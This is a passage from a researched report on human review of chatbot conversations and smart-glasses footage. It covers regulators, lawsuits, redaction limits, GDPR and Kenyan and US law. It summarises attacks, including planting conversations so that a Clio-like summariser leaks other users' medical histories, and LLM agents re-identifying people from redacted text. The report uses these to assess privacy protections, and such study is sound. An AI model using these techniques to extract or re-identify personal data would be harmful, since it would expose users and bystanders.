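So far, officials have mostly asked questions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office was among the first to respond, and Sim reported in *Meta Smart Glasses Under Scrutiny Over Data Privacy Concerns* that the office was contacting Meta. In a letter in early March, the office called the Swedish report "concerning" and asked how Meta processes, stores and reviews data from the glasses. This was a request for information, a smaller step than the investigation some coverage describes, and the office has not publicly found that Meta broke the law.

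The Oversight Lab wrote to Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, on 6 March. According to the Kenyan newspaper Nation, Kassait replied that her office was already investigating, on its own initiative, both the glasses and the use of personal data to train Meta AI. She promised to announce the outcome, but no public report of one has appeared.

Kassait may not be in office to deliver it. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait* that her proposed successor was still awaiting vetting by the National Assembly in November 2026. A change of commissioner need not end the investigation, but it could easily slow it down.

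South Africa's Information Regulator met Meta about its camera glasses in September 2026 and said afterwards that no single law regulates such devices, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *Meta met Information Regulator over its camera glasses*. Neither the meeting nor the statement settles whether the glasses are lawful there.

Hamburg's regulator has produced the most substantial findings. Its 53-page report of 10 September 2026 assessed the glasses under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The regulator concluded that Meta generally can't justify training its models on glasses conversations that include other people's faces or voices. The investigators also concluded that the glasses weren't running face recognition. The companion app contained database tables with names such as "face_group", which suggest that someone had prepared for such a feature,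 but the tables were empty.

The regulator put part of the responsibility on wearers. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) reports that wearers will "generally" not be allowed to record people outside their close family and friends, because the glasses don't give those people enough notice for the wearer to obtain informed consent.

Taken literally, this means that someone who wears the glasses to a café and asks Meta AI to translate the menu should first speak to everyone who might be in the picture, which hardly anyone will do. The rule is defensible because the wearer chooses where to look and can ask. But only Meta can redesign the light or discard pictures that contain strangers before they reach a reviewer. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point about the Roomba tests, arguing that a manufacturer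 that decides how to use the data can't "offload all responsibility" onto the person who takes the device home.

Hamburg's conclusions are a regulator's legal assessment, which a court could reject. The CNIL also made smart glasses a priority of its 2026 presidency of the G7 data protection authorities. CNIL (2026), a joint compendium, sets out their approaches.

### The lawsuits and the senators' inquiry

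Clarkson Law Firm filed the first US class action on behalf of consumers who bought the glasses. It accused Meta of false advertising for selling them as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending footage to human reviewers abroad.

Bystanders can't easily make that complaint, because they bought nothing and may never have seen the advertisement. In August 2026 the plaintiffs extended the case to bystanders, whose claims will have to depend mainly on what Meta did with their images.

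In Germany, the human rights organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint in August against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several eyewear retailers. It argues that selling the glasses is itself an offence because they are a working camera that looks like ordinary glasses. A criminal complaint asks prosecutors to act and doesn't mean they have charged anyone. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) also calls for a ban on sales of the second-generation Wayfarer model in Germany.

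Another American lawsuit followed at the start of September. It alleges that Meta uses the glasses to train its AI, Hong (2026) reported in *‘Feeding the beast’*. Meta acknowledges that contractors review some of what people share with the assistant, so part of the claim is hardly in dispute. The harder issues are whether wearers agreed to this and what Meta owes everyone else. In October US senators began an inquiry, which can press Meta for answers but can't award damages. The claims in all these cases remain allegations.

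Bystanders who want to sue also have trouble proving that they were affected. A buyer can produce a receipt, but a bystander usually cannot know whether the glasses took a picture, whether the blurring worked or whether an annotator in Nairobi opened the file. If any record of that exists, Meta or its vendor holds it.

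## Whether removing names protects the people in the data

When reporters ask about human review, AI companies usually reply that they remove identifying details first. Meta blurs faces, Google and Anthropic detach chats from accounts, and OpenAI runs a filter over the text. People often call the result "anonymous", but most of these steps don't support that claim.

### Redacted, pseudonymised and anonymous data

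Redacted data has particular items, such as names and phone numbers, deleted or masked, but a reader may still be able to work out who the person is. Pseudonymised data has no direct identifiers, but somebody with further information could still link it to a person. For example, a hospital that replaces patients' names with numbers and keeps the matching list has pseudonymised its records. Data is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people in it.

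The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, proposed three criteria for anonymity in draft guidelines (EDPB, 2026). *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains them. No combination of details should belong to just one person, nobody should be able to link a person's record to other data about them, and nobody should be able to deduce anything specific and meaningful about them. Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs a closer look. The same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another, because the result depends on what else each organisation knows.

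Suppose a woman in Aldbrook, an invented town of 9,000 people, types: "I'm Helen Marsh, a vet in Aldbrook. I've just been diagnosed with Parkinson's and my hands shake when I operate. Do I have to tell the practice?" The company deletes her name. There are thousands of vets and many people with Parkinson's, but Aldbrook has only six vets, and probably only one of them has just learned that she has Parkinson's. A reviewer who takes a dog to the practice might recognise her at once. A reviewer on another continent could find all six names on the practice's website and would have a one-in-six chance of guessing right.

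Her chat fails all three criteria, so deleting the name only pseudonymised it. Cox described the Project Lily prompts as anonymised in the sense that reviewers see no usernames, but some probably aren't anonymous under the stricter definition.

### What Privacy Filter catches

OpenAI released a public version of its Privacy Filter in April 2026. According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), the filter splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates whether each one belongs to a category of personal information. It uses the words on both sides of each token, which helps it treat "Helen Marsh" as one name. Other software can then replace the flagged text with a label.

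The eight categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates such as birthdays, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None covers jobs, employers or illnesses. The address category can include a town, so when the filter works well it would remove "Aldbrook" as well as Helen's name, which would make her much harder to find. But if she had mentioned the ferry she takes to work, or the zoo whose elephants she treats, the filter would probably leave those clues in.

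The most important figure for users is recall, the share of personal details the filter catches. OpenAI reports 98% recall on its main benchmark, a large set of synthetic texts. Recall fell to 79.5% on synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, which are closer to the chats people would least like a stranger to read. Training the filter on a tenth of that dataset's training examples raised recall to 96%. In its own work, OpenAI uses a version with extra training, which may do better than the public model described here.

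OpenAI says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool". It warns that the filter can miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming customs, and that performance may drop outside English and the Latin alphabet. In one stress test, the filter caught 41% of private addresses when the sentence had just introduced them as addresses, and 21% when they appeared with no other words.

Outside tests have found worse results. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the public model on 32 benchmarks and found recall of 70% to 85% on most of the personal-data sets. The scoring was stricter than OpenAI's because it counted a half-masked name as a miss. The model did worst on names and addresses.

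Uppala measured scores close to zero for text in Arabic and Cyrillic script, while OpenAI reported recall of 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Uppala used a general name-recognition benchmark, which may include many public figures, and OpenAI trained the filter to leave public information alone. But the filter scored several times higher on Latin-script text in the same benchmark, so it is probably somewhat weaker in other scripts.

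### How often something gets through

A small miss rate adds up over a chat with several identifiers. If the filter catches each identifier with probability 0.97 and a chat contains five, it misses at least one in 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%, of such chats. The share is just under 10% with OpenAI's headline recall of 98%, and 68% with the 79.5% recall on medical and legal text. These last two figures are approximations, because OpenAI measured recall by token and a name can span several tokens.

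The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, so missing one identifier doesn't make the filter more likely to miss the next. Real misses probably cluster. If Helen had an unusual surname and used it five times, the filter might miss it every time. In the extreme case where the filter catches all five identifiers or none, only 3% of chats would leak anything, but each of those would leak all five. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate how many chats leak something and understate how much the worst ones leak.

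Name removal often fails in long documents. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested software for hiding names and race-related details in criminal case files, and found that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases. If the filter caught 97% of names and its misses were independent, a file would need about 36 names to fail that often. Either the files contained many names, or the filter caught less than 97% of the names, or both. Many people named in a case file are bystanders, such as victims and witnesses.

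### Finding people whose names are gone

Researchers knew long before chatbots that a few ordinary facts can single someone out. Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans. Later researchers matched "anonymous" Netflix ratings to public film reviews. But these methods needed structured data, and identifying someone from ordinary writing took an investigator hours.

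Language models have made it cheap to identify people from text after their names are removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn page are easier to find than most.

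Attempts to identify people in 1,250 interviews about AI at work give a better indication of the risk for less exposed people. Anthropic published the interviews in December 2025 after removing some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers and identified 6 of 24 scientists. Lermen and colleagues then identified 9 of 33. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The scientists were easier to identify because they had described work already online under their names.

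Nobody can be certain those matches are right, since Anthropic didn't publish the participants' names. Wen and Li therefore had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people whose identities they knew. The best models named the right person in about 48% of them.

They also tested masking on 143 of these interviews, using Microsoft's Presidio, a common redaction tool. At least one of 12 model set-ups still named the right person in 85.3% of them. At least one set-up had already identified the person in each of the 143 before masking, so the figure measures how little masking helped rather than anyone's overall risk. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 62% after masking. The clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and a period of years.

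Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy to 34%. But it would often defeat the purpose of the rating. If the software changed Helen's Parkinson's to a broken wrist, the rater would be judging advice about a different problem.

A contractor rating dozens of chats a day has little reason to look anyone up, and most users don't have enough about them online for a search to identify them. The risk is greater for people with distinctive jobs and a public profile, and it increases if someone copies the chats out of the rating system. A memories summary like those in Project Lily also adds clues that wouldn't be in the chat.

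### The harm that redaction leaves in place

Being identified and being read by a stranger are separate harms, as they were for the woman who confessed to stealing from her sister. Redaction makes Helen's clients less likely to find out about her tremor, but it does almost nothing to keep a stranger from reading about her illness, because the rater needs that information to judge the answer. The EU's top court drew a similar distinction when it ruled that a company's duty to inform people doesn't depend on whether the recipient can identify them, as Constantin reported.

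A company could mask intimate details too, but people don't agree on which ones. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) compared 85 participants' choices of what to mask in documents with the researchers' labels. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the labels for details that should always be masked, but with only 47.7% of those for details whose sensitivity depends on context.

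Masking more also makes the rater's work harder. On the medical and legal text, only 41% of what Privacy Filter masked counted as personal under the dataset's labels. Some of the rest was still worth masking, because the dataset counts only the writer's own details as personal. For example, masking the name of the writer's sister counts as an error, even though it protects her privacy.

The surest way to prevent strangers from reading private chats is to use something else. Companies and researchers have tried several substitutes.

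### Chats from volunteers

Volunteers can export their chat history and give it to researchers. In Europe they have a legal right to a copy of their data, which participants used in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, describes software that removes names and contact details in the donor's browser before anything leaves the computer. The researchers still don't publish the conversations, because several years of life events can identify someone without a name.

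People still read some donated chats. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), for example, researchers used the raw text of paid volunteers' conversations for annotation and validation. The volunteers had agreed to share their chats for research, which most ordinary chatbot users haven't, but the people they mentioned in those chats weren't given that choice.

The main worry is that donors differ from everyone else. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that donors had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day and non-donors 0.259, which is somewhat reassuring. However, both groups came from an already selected set of established users, and people who use ChatGPT equally often may not talk about similar things. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which used donated conversations with companion chatbots, warns that users choose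 what to share. For example, someone may donate a year of conversations about recipes but leave out one in which they asked about suicide.

Researchers can find rare and serious cases through donated chats if they go looking for them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) drew on 390,447 messages from 19 people, many of them members of a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. These chats are valuable for studying how a delusion develops, but they can't show how common delusions are among users.

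### Invented prompts

A developer can also pay people to write prompts, or have a model generate them. The software developer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic employee who said the company looks at which topics come up in real use, then commissions and generates new data on those topics. hugobowne's *Clio*, a page of notes on one of the company's system cards, reports that topics from real use also informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of what Claude Mythos Preview prefers to do.

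Invented text can be convincing. When Wen and Li asked 30 people to sort real interviews from synthetic ones, the participants were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. But these were calm interviews about work, not messages from people in distress. Even if each invented prompt looks realistic, the set can leave out whole kinds of conversation that nobody thought to ask for, and developers need real use to discover those.

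Synthetic text isn't automatically anonymous either. Models could identify people from Wen and Li's invented interviews because they contained real facts. If a developer has a model rewrite Helen's chat but keeps the vet, the town and the illness, the rewrite protects her very little.

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets staff study how people use Claude without opening their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a set question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few users or conversations. A model then writes a description of each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. Staff see the descriptions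 and the number of conversations in each group.

Clio recovered the categories of 19,476 synthetic chats with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In 2026 Anthropic used Clio to let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Anthropic also gave the results to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify a user and couldn't.

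Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success in *CLIOPATRA*, where they attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They planted conversations to make the summaries reveal what another user had written. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats, and were almost never wrong when they named a disease. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked less often as the total number of chats grew.

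Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls this kind of attack possible but very difficult in practice, because an outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. Both points seem fair, but an ordinary user is still probably much safer having their chats summarized by Clio than read by a contractor, because the attacker needs a particular target and a lot of effort. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, achieved with random noise, that adding or removing one user's data barely changes the results.

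Summaries lose rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't pick out an individual case of extreme misuse, which may matter most. Mistakes in a description are also hard to notice when nobody can read the chats behind it. Anthropic warns outside researchers that Claude's descriptions of problems tend to be too negative, and that it may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it lacked caveats. Claude will also report a fault in every conversation if the question requires it to name one.

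Clio doesn't end human reading of conversations at Anthropic either. For safety work, the company switches off some of Clio's protections, can trace results back to accounts, and lets a small number of authorised staff read flagged conversations. Developers also can't judge which of two answers to Helen was better from a summary of what thousands of people asked.

### AI raters

An AI rater can protect the people in the data because it rates the same answers to the same chat as a human rater would, so no stranger has to read the chat. It can also rate far more answers than people could.

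The weakness of using a model as the rater is that it may share the chatbot's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer 10% of the time and the rater misses one bad answer in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of all answers are both bad and approved. But if the rater tends to approve the same wrong answers that the chatbot tends to give, the figure could be close to 10%, and the chatbot would still score very well. As in the redaction calculation, the result depends on whether errors are independent, but here clustered errors make the result worse.

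Protecting users' privacy can lead developers to choose AI raters from the same company as the model being rated. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI chats and a Claude model to judge Claude chats, so as not to send people's conversations to another company. But models from the same company probably share more blind spots than models from different ones.

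OpenAI's work on Privacy Filter is a small example of how much an AI rater's reliability can vary between tasks. When the filter flagged something that the benchmark hadn't labelled as personal, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the benchmark was wrong. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. When GPT-5.4 judged details that the benchmark had labelled but the filter had missed, it agreed with people only 85% of the time, and OpenAI didn't use those judgements.

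The less reliable judgements were about the filter's possible misses, which matter most for privacy. OpenAI had also used GPT-5 models to label some of the filter's training data, so the rater and the filter may apply some of the same standards for what counts as personal. The 85% figure doesn't prove this, since those cases may have been harder. But OpenAI discovered the lower reliability only because people checked the model's decisions. A developer using AI raters on private chats needs the same kind of human check, and donated conversations are suitable for it because the people who wrote them agreed to share them.

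## Notice, consent and data protection law for reviewed data

Privacy law still applies when a company shows a reviewer a chat that could identify its writer, even if software has removed the name. The EU's GDPR has some of the most developed rules. It allows human review, but the company must have a legal basis for it, tell people about it and protect the data wherever it goes.

Helen Marsh, the vet from the earlier example, asked a chatbot whether she had to tell her practice about her Parkinson's. Suppose Aldbrook is in Ireland, the company deleted her name, and a contractor for a vendor in Nairobi reads her question and rates four answers to it. If Helen complained, a regulator would first ask whether her chat is personal data, because GDPR covers only personal data.

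### Whether the chat is personal data, and who answers for it

Personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Helen's chat is personal data for the chatbot company as long as the company can connect it to her account. It is less clear whether the chat is personal data for the vendor, which has no account records.

Under the CJEU's 2025 ruling in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), text with the names removed can fall outside the definition of personal data for a vendor, but only if the vendor can't undo the removal or identify the writer in some other way, such as by cross-checking the text against other information. The court, the EU's highest, disregards methods that would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

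Helen is one of six vets in Aldbrook, so her chat is probably personal data for the vendor too, but a question about back pain with no other details probably isn't. More chats will count as personal data as AI agents make it easier to identify people.

When a chatbot company hires a vendor to review users' chats, the company is the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is normally a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. GDPR requires a contract between them that binds the vendor's staff to confidentiality and bars the vendor from subcontracting the work without the company's permission. If the vendor kept a user's chat to train its own rating software, it would become a controller for that use and need its own legal basis. Otherwise, the user's complaint is mainly against the chatbot company.

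### Consent and its four conditions

GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can rely on its contract with the user when it reads a chat to answer a support request, and on legal obligation when the law requires it to look at a report of abuse. For routine rating, the realistic grounds are consent and legitimate interests. Relying on legitimate interests doesn't require the user's agreement, but the company must show that the user's interests don't outweigh its own.

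Consent counts only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Helen gives it freely if she can refuse without losing something unrelated, such as her chat history. It is specific if she agrees to a particular use, informed if she knows who will use her data and for what, and unambiguous if she gives it through a clear action. She must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it.

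Helen doesn't consent by leaving ChatGPT's default-on training switch alone, because she has done nothing to agree. In a 2019 case about Planet49's online lottery, the CJEU ruled that a box the company has ticked in advance doesn't count as consent. An "Accept" button above a switch that is already on, like the one Anthropic showed existing users in 2025, probably has the same weakness.

An opt-in setting can meet all four conditions, but the wording matters. If Helen turns on a switch labelled "help improve our products", she has acted clearly and freely but may not know that a person will read about her tremor. In *EDPS v SRB* the court said that whether consent is valid depends partly on whether people first received the information the law entitles them to, including who will get their data. A better label would be "let our staff and contractors read some of your chats", though fewer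 people would opt in.

A line in a privacy policy is the weakest of the three. Helen can use the chatbot for years without opening the policy, and continuing to type isn't a clear act of agreement to anything in it. Gemini's on-screen line about human reviewers gives much better notice, but it isn't consent either.

Default-on settings can still be legal, but a company that uses one has to rely on legitimate interests, and the switch is then a way to object.

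### Health information

GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including information about a person's health, religion or sex life. Companies may use this data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. The obvious exception for Helen's diagnosis is explicit consent, but a company can't get that through a setting that is on by default.

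In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the company was looking for such data. It also held that the ban can cover a whole batch of data if the company collects sensitive and ordinary items together and cannot separate them. A company therefore has little room to argue that it never set out to collect diagnoses and that most chats contain none.

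Taken literally, this ban would rule out training or testing on ordinary chats without explicit consent, since almost any large set will mention somebody's illness. Regulators have generally not applied it that strictly. But a company that wanted to respect the ban would at least try to keep health chats away from general raters. OpenAI's public Privacy Filter has no category for illnesses, so it isn't designed to screen out these chats.

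### What the company has to tell users

When a company collects personal data from people, GDPR requires it to tell them in clear and plain language who will receive the data, or at least what kinds of recipient will. *EDPS v SRB* was about whether that duty still applies when the recipient can't identify them.

The case began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and passed 1,104 of them to the consulting firm Deloitte, each with a random code instead of a name. Only the SRB could match the codes to the people who wrote the comments. Its privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and five complaints followed.

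The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies use data, reprimanded the SRB. The SRB argued that it had no duty to mention Deloitte because the comments weren't personal data in Deloitte's hands. A lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023 because the EDPS hadn't examined the matter from Deloitte's point of view.

In September 2025 the CJEU overturned that judgment. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the duty to inform is part of the relationship between a person and the body that collects their data. It therefore applies at the time of collection and depends on whether the collector can identify the person. The court reasoned that people need to know where their data may go to decide whether to hand it over.

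Rating chats is quite similar, since people write down their thoughts, a company removes their names, and an outside firm reads the text. Constantin applied the ruling to Project Lily and concluded that OpenAI's duty to tell users didn't depend on whether a contractor could identify who wrote a prompt. This seems right, and it means that a company can't answer a complaint about notice by saying it removed the names first.

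The ruling arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but this limit matters little. That regulation is meant to match GDPR, and Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) points out that the relevant definition and duties are identical. A limit more useful to companies is that they may name only categories of recipient. A privacy policy that lists "service providers" arguably satisfies that rule without saying that people will read the chats. Helen could argue that such wording isn't clear or plain, but the court didn't have to decide how much detail is enough.

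The court accepted that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, but it didn't rule on what difference Deloitte's contract made, which leaves some uncertainty about hired firms. In its oral pleading, EDPS (2025) had called it "wholly artificial" to separate Deloitte's perspective from the SRB's, because both used the comments for the same purpose. A rating vendor works under much closer instructions than an independent valuer, so it has a weaker claim to be an outsider. The court sent the case back to the lower court to decide a separate complaint about the EDPS's procedure.

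The duty is weaker for bystanders. If Helen's chat mentions her sister, GDPR in principle requires the company to inform the sister as well, but it makes an exception where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company would have a good argument that it can't track down everyone its users mention.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI, the best-known attempt to enforce these rules against a chatbot company. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the Garante concluded OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not properly informed users. Constantin reported that €9 million of the fine was for the missing legal basis. The Garante also objected to the lack of age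 checks and to OpenAI's failure to notify it of a data breach in March 2023. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and went to court.

On 18 March 2026, a judge in Rome annulled the whole decision against OpenAI because the wrong regulator had made it. Under GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main office. According to the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante notified OpenAI of its charges on 26 January 2024, and Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary twenty days later. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by then, but the judge held that it should have passed the file to Ireland because the Garante hadn't yet reached a final decision.

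OpenAI raised ten objections, and the judge decided only the first. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI had a legal basis for its training or that its privacy policy was good enough. None of the alleged breaches concerned people reading chats, so the fine would have been only indirect guidance on human review even if the judge had upheld it.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the system concentrates power in one country's regulator and gives companies a reason to set up there. The judge was concerned that sorting breaches by type would split a single case among several authorities, without anyone being sure in advance which one was in charge. Both points are fair. Under this system, a user's complaint about ChatGPT from Rome or Berlin now depends largely on the regulator in Dublin.

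### Sending the chat to Kenya

GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of Europe. European regulators say that letting a company outside Europe view data on a screen counts as sending it, so the rule applies to the chatbot company when the vendor's staff in Nairobi read Helen's chat, even if the chat stays on a server in Dublin.

Compliance is easiest when the European Commission has decided that another country's law protects personal data about as well as the EU's. Companies can then send data there without extra paperwork under what is called an adequacy decision. Otherwise, they mostly rely on standard contract terms that the Commission has approved. Helen could enforce many of those terms against the vendor herself, but she would first have to find out which vendor it was.

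Kenya doesn't have an EU adequacy decision yet but may get one soon. On 16 November 2026, McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, and Kassait, Kenya's outgoing data commissioner, announced progress towards a mutual arrangement, the first between the EU and an African country (McGrath and Kassait, 2026, *Joint press statement*). The two sides have concluded the technical negotiations (Musoba, 2026, *Kenya and EU Advance Data-Transfer Pact*), but the arrangement is not in force. The Commission still has to adopt a formal decision, after an opinion from the EU's privacy regulators and a vote by member states.

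Musoba's earlier article, *Kenya Nears EU Data Agreement for Outsourcing Ambitions* (2026), presented the deal as a boost for outsourcing. It probably would be, and more Europeans' chats and footage could then reach Nairobi. But an adequacy decision covers only the transfer, so the chatbot company would still need a legal ground for showing anyone Helen's chat, and would still have to tell her.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles GDPR. It requires a lawful ground, notice and special care with sensitive data, and it applies to companies established in Kenya that handle data there. A Nairobi vendor therefore has duties towards Helen even if she has never visited the country. The Act is broader than GDPR in one respect. Its list of sensitive data includes property details and family details, such as the names of a person's spouse and children, so many chats that GDPR doesn't treat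 as sensitive would count as sensitive in Kenya.

Kenya's penalties are much smaller than the GDPR's. The Kenyan regulator can fine a company up to 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, which is negligible for a large AI company. The GDPR maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Data protection law is also harder to enforce when the client is in another country. In allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026), Kassait said that organisations sometimes feed personal data into AI tools for a new purpose, and asked, "Did they tell the data subject that the data will be repurposed?" Her office has published guidance on AI, but she listed legal reforms to help it pursue cases across borders as unfinished business. The office can inspect a vendor in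 Nairobi fairly easily, but it has much less power over the foreign client that chose what to send there.

### American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. A company usually doesn't need a legal ground to show a chat to a contractor, so a user who objects has to identify a specific law the company broke.

The most common claim is deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and many states let consumers sue on similar grounds. In a close precedent from 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used them to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete algorithms built from unlawfully reviewed videos. Amazon denied that Ring had broken the law.

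Deception claims depend on what a company promised. The buyers suing over Meta's glasses can cite advertisements about privacy, and the ChatGPT users in the proposed class action also say OpenAI misled them. A company that promises little is harder to sue for deception, even if it shows reviewers the same material.

Wiretap laws prohibit intercepting the contents of a private communication, whether or not a company promised to keep it private. California's version requires the consent of everyone involved and allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which could add up to an enormous total for millions of users. But these laws are hard to apply to chatbots. Helen sent her message to the chatbot company, so the company can argue that it was a party to the conversation and couldn't have intercepted it. It can also argue that the contractor didn't intercept the message but read a stored copy later.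 Her lawyers would have to argue that the vendor was an eavesdropper, and American courts disagree about when an outside firm working for a website counts as one. People whom a voice assistant recorded by accident, as in the lawsuits that Apple and Google settled, had a better argument because they weren't talking to the company.

State privacy laws are closer to the European approach. California requires larger businesses to tell people what they collect and why, and lets people limit some uses of their sensitive data. Individuals can sue under that law only over certain data breaches. Washington State's My Health My Data Act would probably help Helen most, because it requires consent to use health information for anything beyond the service the person asked for, and she could sue over violations. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, usually wouldn't help, because it covers doctors, insurers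 and their contractors, not a chatbot that someone consults at home.

### Changes the EU is considering

The European Commission proposed changes to GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act is already law, but as of December 2026 the part on personal data is not, so the definition of personal data and the legal basis for AI training are unchanged.

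The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that data wouldn't count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. The member states rejected this. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position they agreed in the Council of the EU in October 2026 keeps the current wording.

Some of the idea survives in a new article on pseudonymised data. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), such data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the people in it, which is close to what the CJEU held. But anyone who handles data on a controller's behalf would always remain under GDPR. This would largely settle the question about hired firms that *EDPS v SRB* left open. A vendor rating chats on a client's instructions would still be covered, even if it didn't have the users' names.

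The Council's text would also state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states still opposed such an article in April. Many companies already rely on this ground, so the article would mainly make their legal position safer. Health and other sensitive data could appear in training sets only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

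It isn't clear how this would work with human review. A rater who reads about Helen's Parkinson's has presumably found health data on the company's behalf, which suggests the company should delete the chat rather than collect four ratings of it. Parliament expects to adopt its own position around February 2027, and the negotiations that follow could change any of this.

The privacy group noyb, in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), objects that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful without consent, including data from people who had never been an AI company's customers and chats they wrote decades ago. It also points out, correctly, that the safeguards the article mentions, including a right to object, already exist. Its claim that such use would become lawful automatically is probably too strong, since Cornelißen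 notes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. But regulators might find it harder to rule against a company once the law named AI development as a legitimate interest.

### The case for legitimate interests

A company relying on legitimate interests has to pass three tests. It needs a genuine and lawful aim, it has to show that using the data is necessary for that aim, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the aim.

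The best argument for human review on this basis is that it makes chatbots safer. People in distress are probably among the least likely to volunteer their chats, so developers that asked first would see relatively few chats from the users most at risk of harm. Any one user is unlikely to have a chat read in a given year, but all users benefit from a safer model. Hospitals use similar reasoning when they audit patients' records without asking each patient.

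However, people who audit hospital records usually have a professional duty of secrecy, and patients broadly expect hospitals to check their own work. The users whose prompts went to Project Lily apparently did not expect such review. Poor notice is itself a breach of GDPR, and it also weakens the case for legitimate interests, which depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. People who don't know their data is being reviewed are also unlikely to use their right to object.

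Other companies would also find it hard to argue that reviewing users' data is necessary, because Apple switched to volunteers and its own employees, even if that gave it a worse sample. Donated or invented chats would probably be enough for most of the style ratings in Project Lily.

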